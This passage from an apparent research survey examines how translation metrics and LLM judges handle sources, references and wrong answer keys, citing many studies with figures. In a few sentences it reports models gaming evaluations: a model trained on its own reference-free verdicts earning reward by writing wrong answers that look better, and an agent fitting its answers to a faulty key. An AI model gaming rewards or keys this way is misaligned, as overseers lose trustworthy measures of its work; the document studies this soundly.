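The published columns for precision and recall appear to be swapped. AIP, an entry built on OpenAI's reasoning models, had instructions to mark only errors it was sure of, and as few characters as possible. For English–Egyptian Arabic, its published precision is 2.51% and its recall 30.41%. Both shares have the same overlap on top, so dividing recall by precision gives the number of characters the system marked for each one the annotators marked:

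30.41 / 2.51 ≈ 12.

But the annotators had marked many entire segments as wrong, often because the translation was in standard Arabic, so AIP can't have marked twelve times as much as they did. If the precision and recall columns are exchanged, which leaves F1 unchanged, AIP marked about a twelfth as much, which fits its instructions. On this reading, GemSpanEval's average recall was 27.7% and its precision 10.9%, while AIP's recall was 9.8% and its precision 20.2%.

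Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) rescored the task in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* and also found that AIP had high precision and low recall. They objected to counting characters because a long error then weighs more than a short one of equal severity. Their method, MPP, pairs each passage the system marked with at most one that the annotators marked, and gives every passage equal weight. Suppose the annotators mark "accepted" in candidate B and the system marks "accepted the application". The overlap is 8 characters, so recall for this pair is 8/8, but precision is 8/24, or one third, because the system marked too much. The method then averages precision over all the system's passages and recall over all the annotators' passages, counting any passage without a partner as zero.

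These are some of the results for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, the two pairs with MQM annotations. Perrella and colleagues ran Qwen3 and Claude themselves, without references.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 17.4% | 31.5% | 22.4% |
| GemSpanEval, no reference | 16.3% | 28.6% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.5% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| GemSpanEval, with reference | 16.6% | 25.3% | 19.8% |
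| AIP, second entry | 37.3% | 12.0% | 18.2% |
| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 version | 24.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

Even the system with the highest recall missed more than two thirds of what the annotators marked, and GemSpanEval found slightly more without a reference than with one.

Some of what the systems missed may not have been clear errors, though. When Perrella and colleagues scored professional annotators against one another on older test sets, the annotators' recall was only 25% to 45%. The best annotators still clearly outscored the systems in English–German, but in English–Chinese Qwen3 came within a tenth of a point of them.

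The human lead in Lavie and colleagues' figures also depends heavily on Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, four languages in which annotators often rejected entire segments. On the other ten pairs, the second annotations averaged about 27% and the best system about 11%. Some of the second annotations may have come from the same person as the first, which would make humans look more consistent than they are.

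Averaging scores across translations can hide missed errors altogether. WMT's 2025 report also gives an F1 computed for each translation and then averaged. A system that marks nothing scores 1 on a translation without errors. In WMT's 2024 English–Spanish test set, 77% of translations had no marked errors, so a system that never marked anything would score 0.77. This kind of average rose when Perrella and colleagues deleted some of the systems' marks at random. The GPT-4.1 version of AutoLQA, which found under 6% of the errors, came first of 13 by the per-translation average and last when they pooled all the passages.

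Some of the missed errors were very large. Several translation systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their output still reached the human evaluation because WMT's automatic filter had not flagged it. Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could pick out translations that humans had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best possible cut-off for each evaluator. For Serbian, the second annotations had an F1 of 86% and the best LLM judge 74%. TASER reached 56% with a reference and 23% without one, so here the reference helped expose a failure that a judge reading the source had missed. For Egyptian Arabic, many evaluators scored 76%, but so did a control that never saw the translation.

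Undetected translation errors can also affect later tests, because developers often translate English benchmarks into other languages. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that translation errors in such benchmarks are associated with measurable drops in accuracy, even after controlling for models' performance on the English originals.

### Passing a translation without a human check

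For 2026, WMT changed its error-marking task in ways that bear on missed errors. It adopted MPP with pooled passages and made a major error count four times as much as a minor one. It also added a separate field for omissions, because a system can't mark missing words.

WMT (2026) also introduced a task in which systems decide whether a translation is free of errors. The aim is to find segments that a company could publish without a human check. A segment counts as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. Systems aren't allowed to use a reference, because a company about to publish a new translation wouldn't have one.

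Unless a team opts out, its entry in the error-marking task also counts as an entry in this one, and a segment in which it marks nothing counts as error-free. A system with low recall therefore passes many segments that contain errors. If a system finds 31% of errors and raises no false alarms, it would pass 69% of segments containing a single error. It would pass 33% of segments containing three errors (0.69³) if its chances of finding each error are independent.

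WMT ranks the entries by the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of error-free segments that the system passes, TN the number of faulty ones it rejects, FP the number of faulty ones it passes (lenient errors), and FN the number of error-free ones it rejects (strict errors). Suppose 20 of 100 segments are error-free:

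| System | Error-free segments passed | Faulty segments passed | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Cautious | 5 | 0 | 85% | 0.46 |
| Generous | 15 | 15 | 80% | 0.49 |

A system that rejects everything, which is one of WMT's baselines, has an MCC of 0 by convention, because the formula gives 0/0. But MCC ranks the generous system above the cautious one, although half of what the generous system passes is faulty. The cautious system is surely better for a company that wants to publish without checking. WMT also plans to report precision, which would be 100% for the cautious system and 50% for the generous one.

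### What looser matching lets in

The ACES results show that a metric that compares meaning rather than wording can fail to penalize a translation in the wrong language. When the choice is between a good paraphrase and a near-copy of the reference with one wrong noun, MetricX-23 is right on 90% of items and chrF on 15%. When the wrong translation is in a language related to the target language, MetricX-23 is right on only 26% and chrF on 85%.

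Whether a looser matching rule helps depends on how often the system being judged is right. In Feng and colleagues' pilot, accepting any answer that contained a reference, instead of requiring an exact match, recovered about 25% of the correct answers and let in about 8% of the wrong ones. The looser rule worked well there because most of the answers were correct. If only 20 of every 100 answers had been correct, the same rates would have recovered about five correct answers and let in about six wrong ones. The 8% comes from only two answers, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

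## Which evidence the judge follows when its sources disagree

An evaluator can receive several texts and still base its score almost entirely on one of them. If the board rejects the application in both the German source and the English reference, a metric that ignores the source can score a candidate translation as accurately as one that reads both. This reliance on one text becomes visible only when the source and the reference conflict, or when an LLM judge has learned something that contradicts the reference. Some researchers have therefore created such conflicts on purpose and measured which evidence the evaluator follows.

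### Replacing the source or the reference

Gain and colleagues tested three hybrid metrics on 6,902 good translations from ACES, in 14 translation directions. They scored each translation with its own source and reference, then with an unrelated source, and then with an unrelated reference.

Suppose the translation is candidate A, "On May 3 the application was turned down by the board." If the source becomes "Der Zug nach Wien fährt heute nicht" (the train to Vienna isn't running today), A no longer translates it, and its score should collapse. If only the reference changes, to "The train to Vienna isn't running today", A is still a correct translation of its source, and its score should hardly move. The test compares the two drops:

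Δ_source = M(s, g, r) − M(s′, g, r)

Δ_reference = M(s, g, r) − M(s, g, r′)

The reference has more influence than the source if Δ_reference divided by Δ_source is above 1. The signs are reversed for MetricX because a lower score is better.

| Metric | Everything matches | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Ratio | Examples where the reference matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 | 99.5% |
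| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24 | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.3 | 74.9% |

COMET gave a score of 0.84 to a sentence that had nothing to do with its source, almost as high as its score for a correct translation. The unrelated source lowered the score in 98% of examples, so COMET doesn't ignore the source altogether, but the drop was tiny.

MetricX's ratio was 1.68 for translation into English and 0.99 for translation from English, though the pairs translated from English varied from 0.80 for English–German to 1.70 for English–Russian. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, but they can't test this because every pair includes English.

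A metric with a ratio near 1 can still depend heavily on the reference. For translations out of English, an unrelated reference worsened MetricX's score by 10.7 points on a 25-point scale, although the translations were as good as before. MetricX penalized any mismatch, whichever text caused it. A metric that treated the source as the authority would have a large Δ_source and a Δ_reference close to zero. None of the three metrics came close to this in any of the 14 directions.

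COMET embeds each text separately before comparing them, which helps to explain its result. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) tried to locate translation errors from COMET's internal representation of each word. They looked for words in the candidate that resembled nothing in the reference or nothing in the source, then checked these against the errors that professionals had marked. The reference gave an AUROC of 0.679 and the source 0.614. Using both gave 0.669, so adding the source to the reference did not help. Rei and colleagues conclude that such metrics may largely ignore the source, and *ACES* reports the same tendency.

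Training probably encourages metrics to favor the reference over the source. Two English sentences are easier to compare than an English one and a German one, and in the training data the reference nearly always translates the source accurately. A metric can therefore predict human scores well without learning to compare the translation with the source.

### Whether an unrelated reference is a fair test

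Translators misread words and leave things out, but they seldom translate the wrong sentence. The planted errors that Kim and colleagues used allow a comparison with milder faults. These are the average losses when the reference changed and the candidate stayed the same:

| Change to the reference | XCOMET-XXL (scale of 0 to 1) | MetricX-24 (25-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring sentence replaces it | 0.463 | 7.11 |
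| Typos in 30%, 60% or 90% of it | 0.326 | 8.10 |
| A negation added or removed | 0.073 | 1.16 |

Reversing the meaning of the reference lowered the candidate's score only about a sixth as much as replacing the reference with another sentence. Typos in the reference lowered the score far more than the reversal did, even though a reader could often still work out what the reference meant. We can therefore infer little from the ratios in the replacement test about how much an ordinary reference error lowers a score.

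The small loss for a flipped negation is also ambiguous, because a metric could produce it either by checking the source or by overlooking the word "not". To tell these apart, a tester needs a candidate that repeats the reference's mistake, such as candidate B paired with a reference in which the board "accepted" the application. Only a metric that uses the German sentence would then lower B's score. The unrelated source in Gain and colleagues' test is an extreme version of this case, and COMET failed it. Their test can fairly show which input has more influence, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the harm.

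### Whether the source should govern

An example from Gain and colleagues shows why they want the source to take precedence over the reference. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the target language requires a choice, the translator who writes the reference will pick one, say Mohan. A system that picks Ravi contradicts the reference but not the source, so nothing in the source justifies marking it down.

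Evidence from early LLM judges seems to point the other way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, gave judges the candidate alone, or together with the source, the reference or both. They then counted how many pairs of translation systems GPT-3.5 put in the same order as human raters:

| GPT-3.5 sees | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|
| Candidate only | 75.9% |
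| Candidate and source | 87.6% |
| Candidate and reference | 89.1% |
| All three | 87.6% |

Huang and colleagues measure each input's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across every order in which the inputs could be introduced. The source adds 11.7 points if it comes first but subtracts 1.5 if the reference is already there, so its value is (11.7 − 1.5)/2 = 5.1. The reference adds 13.2 points if it comes first and nothing if it follows the source, so its value is 6.6. The two inputs were almost equally useful for ranking systems, but largely duplicated each other. For individual segments, the reference was clearly more useful, and the source's value was close to zero.

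Gain and colleagues reply that dropping the source for this reason would "optimize the evaluator around its weakness". That seems right, and the weakness may have shrunk since GPT-3.5. In the 2026 WMT results described earlier, Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with human scores better when given only the source than COMET-22 did with a reference. Those results don't show which text Gemini would follow if it had both the source and a reference and they conflicted.

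Still, a judge that reads the source badly shouldn't always prefer its own reading. Let e be the probability that the reference is wrong on some point, and m the probability that the judge has misread the source there. If the two errors are independent, and cases where both occur are rare enough to ignore, then when the judge's reading and the reference disagree,

P(the reference is wrong) = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)].

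When the judge's reading of the source disagrees with the reference, the reference is more likely to be wrong only if its error rate, e, is greater than the rate at which the judge misreads sources, m. If 5% of references are wrong and the judge misreads 10% of sources, the reference is wrong in only 32% of disagreements. If the judge misreads 2%, the reference is wrong in 72%. The source always defines what a correct translation is, but a judge should follow its own reading of the source only if that reading is more reliable than the reference.

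The judge may also see only one sentence of the source, even though the translator read the whole article. Kim and colleagues point out that a reference can contain clues that a single source sentence lacks, such as whether *Antrag* means a motion or an application.

### Swapping the answer key

On factual questions, an LLM judge may also have its own knowledge of the answer. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that knowledge contradicts the reference. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each reference with a false one. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, while a plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the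 plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

Each question also has two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one, which gives four pairings. The table illustrates them with another of the paper's questions, about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The percentages show how often two judges gave the required verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps.

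| Reference | Candidate | Required verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 14.0% | 98.8% |

The required verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference. Accuracy with the original reference is the average of the upper two rows, and accuracy with the swapped reference is the average of the lower two. The difference between them is the accuracy gap:

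gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4o's upper two figures average 97.0%, so the paper's tables don't quite agree, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The lower rows show that GPT-4o's 49.8% reflects a more regular pattern than guessing. A judge that used only its own knowledge would accept Shere Khan and reject Bing Russell whatever the reference, and would score 0% with swapped references. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer. It seems to accept an answer only if the answer agrees with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. Lee and colleagues describe such judges as disregarding the reference, but GPT-4o used the false reference to reject the true answer, so their description is only half true of it.

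Other judges came closer to a real override. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer 77% of the time, even though the reference contradicted it.

### Whether better models follow the reference more closely

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. Their evidence supports this only if capacity means size. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap was 44.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 and 49.3 for the 30-billion one. But the versions of these models that reason at length before answering had gaps of 40.0 and 13.8 points, respectively. These results, along with GPT-5's gap of 2.3 points on the same test, make it hard to call the failure a basic limitation of LLM judges. Something in how the newer models learned to reason seems to have reduced it.

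Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give a reason to doubt that newer models are simply better at following the source they are told to use. GPT-5.2 relied too much on its own knowledge when told to answer multiple-choice questions from a passage alone, and too much on the passage when told to ignore it and use its own knowledge. In the first task, it did about 31 points worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with it, the largest such gap among the six models. In the second, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one.

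Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be worse judges, but they tested only GPT-4o, on 50 answers. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In their example, a passage recommends treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer is "Yes." A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because it was potentially harmful. This broke GPT-4o's instructions, though many people would have hesitated too. GPT-5's results as a judge are more direct evidence, at least for short answers, where the judge mainly has to compare two phrases.

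### What causes the rejections

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to what the judge learned in training. The gap was larger when the false reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was someone obscure, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Both results make sense if a judge rejects a reference more readily when it has learned the right answer well.

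The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the required verdict under the standard prompt but not after writing out its reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o based its reasoning on facts that contradicted the reference. For the Mowgli question, GPT-4o said the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer that matched the reference as wrong. The sample shows how these failures happen, but it can't show how often they happen because the researchers selected only failures.

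Their remaining test is harder to interpret. They took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap between the judge's grading accuracy with the original reference and with the new one almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their knowledge. But on these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge. If every contradiction caused failures, accuracy would have been clearly lower with the original reference than with the new one. The near-zero gap suggests that judges followed a reference they disagreed with about as well as one they agreed with.

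This is probably because the judges had learned these answers less firmly and the original references were at least sensible answers to the questions. Bing Russell is not a sensible answer to a question about *The Jungle Book*, so a judge might reasonably treat it as a mistake in the data. Plausible swaps on SciQ also produced a much smaller gap for GPT-4o, 22.0 points instead of 48.7. The failure seems to require a reference that strongly contradicts a well-known fact, which is probably uncommon in real answer keys.

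A small check with ordinary references fits this view. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reviewed 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference treated it as a question about an actress in the 2003 film. The candidate answered about the characters instead, explaining that they have no names. Gemini ignored the reference and accepted this answer from its own knowledge, but its verdict is hard to fault. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 17%.

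### Prompts that were meant to help

Lee and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o follow the reference by changing its prompt. These are the accuracy gaps, in points, for two of the four datasets:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
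| Write out the reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over several written-out reasonings | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction to ignore outside knowledge helped on every dataset but left most of the gap, and examples did little. Having the judge write out its reasoning nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA, but on SciQ it made random swaps much worse, presumably because it gave GPT-4o more chance to recall the true answer. On PopQA, reasoning helped with both kinds of swap, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it helps with plausible swaps and hurts with random ones.

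All these trials used one 2024 judge, GPT-4o, and prompting didn't fix it. GPT-5 followed swapped references closely with the standard prompt.

### Why metrics and judges seem to err in opposite directions

Gain and colleagues criticize translation metrics for relying too much on the reference, while Lee and colleagues criticize LLM judges for relying on it too little. Much of this disagreement arises because Gain and colleagues measure evaluators against the ground truth, while Lee and colleagues measure them against the reference.

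Their experiments are similar enough to compare. Pairing a correct translation with an unrelated reference is like pairing a true answer with a false answer key. Using an unrelated source leaves the translation in agreement with the reference but not with the ground truth, which is like pairing a false answer with a false key that matches it.

| Evaluator | Right candidate, wrong reference | Wrong candidate, matching reference |
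|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the ground truth | High | Low |
| COMET | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | Accepts 8% | Accepts 99% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Accepts 14.5% | Accepts 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Accepts 77% | Accepts 47% |

COMET and GPT-5 both give low marks to a right answer that differs from a wrong reference, and high marks to a wrong answer that matches one. Gain and colleagues count this as a serious fault in COMET, while Lee and colleagues count it as success in GPT-5. XCOMET-XXL and GPT-4o both mark a candidate down if it conflicts with either source of evidence. Only Qwen-2.5-72B leans towards the ground truth, and it still accepts nearly half of the false answers.

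Hybrid metrics and LLM judges still differ in where the evidence that competes with the reference comes from. A hybrid metric has to work out the meaning of a foreign sentence each time, which is harder than comparing a translation with a reference in the same language. An LLM judge has seen well-known facts many times in training, so on SciQ its own knowledge competes strongly with a reference of a few words.

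### Following the reference and being right

A judge can follow the reference or override it, and the reference can be right or wrong. In the table, a judge that overrides the reference is assumed to be wrong in the first row and right in the second.

| | Judge follows the reference | Judge overrides the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
| Reference wrong | Wrong verdict | Right verdict |

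Lee and colleagues' accuracy measure counts every verdict in the left column as a success. Those verdicts are factually right in the top row but wrong in the bottom row, where the judge is required to reject a true answer or accept a false one. The factual accuracy of a judge with swapped references is therefore 100% minus its test score. With random swaps on SciQ, this gives 4.7% for GPT-5, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 64.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B, which reverses their ranking by test score.

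Wrong references are a minority in practice. If a share e of them is wrong, overall factual accuracy is

(1 − e) × accuracy with original references + e × (100% − accuracy with swapped references).

This example sets e at 4% and uses the plausible swaps on SciQ, which look more like real mistakes. GPT-5 scored 99.4% with correct references and 98.1% with swapped ones, which gives 95.5% factual accuracy. GPT-4o scored 99.1% and 77.1%, which gives 96.1%. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 84.7% and 69.1%, which gives only 82.5%, because it loses more accuracy through errors with correct references than it gains by overriding wrong ones.

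GPT-4o's small lead depends on the test's assumption that half of all candidate answers repeat the reference's mistake. A wrong reference more often does harm by leading the judge to reject a right answer, and GPT-4o's knowledge did almost nothing to prevent that. It accepted only 6.3% of true answers that contradicted a plausible false reference, and GPT-5 accepted 3.6%, so developers can't count on such a judge to accept right answers when the reference is wrong.

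A judge should follow the reference when the reference is more reliable than the judge's own knowledge, such as when a fact has changed since the judge's training or the answer depends on a company's own rules. Some developers require judges to follow it. The judge prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of reference-based graders for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself". This makes verdicts predictable, but it also carries every mistake in the reference into the scores.

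*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that converted reviewers' comments on contracts into labels. When a particular string was missing from a record, the program labelled the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that a clause broke the rules. One contract lacked legally required tax clauses, and the AI agent under test correctly reported this. The judge followed its faulty label and counted the report as a false alarm.

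Overriding the reference has the opposite risk. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a judge first answers the question itself and then uses its answer as the reference. Its verdicts improved where its answer was right and got worse where its answer was wrong. The earlier rule for translation applies here too, with m as the probability that the judge's own answer is wrong. In the audit of cybersecurity questions described earlier, when models agreed with one another against the key, they were wrong far more often than the key was. The strongest models may have reached the point where overriding helps more than it hurts, as GPT-6 Astra did on the physics calculations whose official solutions turned out to contain errors.

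More evidence can help when neither the reference nor the judge's memory is reliable. Feng and colleagues tested LLM judges on 26 answers that counted as wrong against the references but that human fact-checkers judged correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts from a search gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. For translation, Gain and colleagues suggest having an LLM judge compare the candidate with the source before it sees the reference, though they note that this still has to be tested. A developer could also ask separately whether an answer matches the reference and whether it is true, and have a person review the cases where the two verdicts differ.

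References known to be wrong are useful for checking an evaluator, because agreement with them can't be a sign of accuracy. Land found that one reward model (a model that scores answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels his method had detected, while comparable models agreed with 38%. The first model may have learned the benchmark's labels in training. The contract tests in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* accidentally included a case whose answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract gives that answer, so an agent with a perfect score on the whole set must have fitted its answers to the key.

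## Judging without a reference

References leave out correct answers, favour one wording and sometimes contain mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to drop them. The judge then has to get its knowledge from somewhere else. For a translation, it can read the source if it knows the language well enough. For a factual question, it must already know the answer or look it up, as FactForm does.

### Whether the judge could have answered the question

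In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much judging depends on the judge's own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease on some telephones affects the first year's accounts. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test for chatbots. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The team left out the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

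Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. The judge had either no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human answer as the reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts, with separate figures for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

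| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If a judge never called a tie, a kappa of 0.86 would mean that it picked the correct response in 93% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.16 would mean 58%, not much better than chance. Using GPT-4o's own answer as a reference helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

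Questions that a model gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons. The last column helps to rule this out, because GPT-4o's agreement fell only from 0.92 to 0.83 when it had a human reference. Most of the drop without one therefore seems to come from missing knowledge. (The human markers had seen the same reference, which may exaggerate its benefit.)

Grading one response at a time was harder. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. A human reference raised its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer to 0.81. Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

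These judges date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current models could surely answer more of them, so they would need the reference less often. But developers keep writing harder questions, and a judge is least likely to correctly answer the questions that best separate the strongest models.

### How many wrong references a judge can tolerate

MT-Bench comes with reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they were using, they found 15 faulty. Some gave the wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The team rewrote all 15 before testing the judges.

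They also made wrong references by editing the human answers to change the final answer but keep the style, and they took random references from unrelated questions. The next table pools the results of all five judges on only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The last two columns split these results by whether the judge itself had answered correctly.

| Reference | All | Judge could answer | Judge could not |
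|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by humans | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

(The random row looks odd, because its total is higher than both of its parts. One of the three figures may be a misprint.)

A judge that followed a wrong reference strictly would reject nearly every response, and constant rejection gives a kappa of zero. The judges scored slightly above zero, mostly because they missed contradictions between a response and the reference. Sometimes, though, a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

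These figures allow a rough estimate of when references stop being worth having. Suppose a share e of them is wrong. For a judge that could answer the question, references and no references are equally good when

0.74(1 − e) + 0.22e = 0.56,

which gives e = 0.35. Kappas don't average exactly like this, so the result is only approximate. Still, 15 faulty references out of 40 is 37.5%, so a knowledgeable judge might have done as well without MT-Bench's references, at least if all 15 had contained wrong final answers. For a judge that could not answer, even a wrong reference did no measurable harm, because 0.24 is about the same as 0.22. Such a judge has little to lose from a doubtful reference and much to gain if it turns out to be right.

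The second row of the table suggests that humans could check model-written references instead of writing their own. GPT-4o's answers, once a human had checked them, were nearly as useful as answers written by humans, and the difference is within the margin of error. However, a judge tends to accept wrong responses from its own model more often than wrong responses from other models. Krumdick and colleagues found that this bias was especially large when the judge used its own answer as the reference or had no reference.

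### Why judges without references are too generous

A judge that doesn't know the answer mostly errs by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what judges knew about a task and then added a reference at different places in the prompt. Across three languages, judges without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human judgments. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

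*Do Before You Judge* compares the share of answers that each of 11 judges accepted with the share that were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share accepted was 1 to 7 percentage points too high. On the harder questions of MMLU Pro, it was 11 to 22 points too high. Part of this difference arises because the models being judged made fewer mistakes on GSM8K, so there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

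Ratings on a scale have a similar problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings changed from one run to the next and bunched near the top of the scale, since most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

Generous verdicts do more damage when developers use them as training rewards. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied models trained on their own verdicts without references. A model's verdict on an answer it has just been shown does not reliably track whether the answer is correct, so during training the model can get a higher reward by writing wrong answers that look better.

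### Answering before judging

A candidate answer can mislead a judge by making a wrong solution look plausible. One defence is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. On MMLU Pro, *Do Before You Judge* found that this worked better than the usual step-by-step reasoning only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. The threshold will differ on other tests.

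Using the judge's own answer as the reference also makes it easier to choose a judge. *Do Before You Judge* reports that without this method, a model's ability to answer a question is only weakly related to its ability to judge other models' answers. After controlling for whether the candidate answer was correct, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. The method raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, so a model's benchmark scores became a better guide to how well it would judge.

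The weak correlation conflicts less than it seems to with the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges did far better on questions they could answer. A correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can be low even when the effect is large. For example, if a judge can answer 70% of the questions, and its verdicts are right on 90% of those and 65% of the rest, the gap is 25 points but the correlation is only about 0.30. The two studies also used different questions and different measures.

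### When the judge has the source

Many outputs come from a text that the judge can read. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared how the same judges evaluated outputs with and without seeing the source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages on the subject and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first passage gave a price per square foot.

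The team tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. One test used claims that humans had checked against documents. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. Without the documents, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With them, even the worst judge scored 0.775, and the best scored 0.795.

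A reference was a poor substitute for the source article when the output was a news summary. A judge given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither the reference nor the article. When the judge had the article, adding the reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, so far more of its complaints were unfounded. This fits the earlier results on story endings, where GPT-4 judged better without the human reference. A reference did help, however, on questions with a single answer.

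Kumar and colleagues also let a system revise its output in response to the judge's criticisms. The system had to follow instructions with conditions that a program could check, and its first drafts met 84% of the conditions. After the system revised in response to a judge that wasn't shown the instructions, its output met only 70%, whereas simply telling it to revise raised the figure to 87%. Hiding the whole task from a judge is an unusually harsh test, but the figure fell nearly as far when the judge was shown the user's request without the conditions.

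### Scoring a translation from its source

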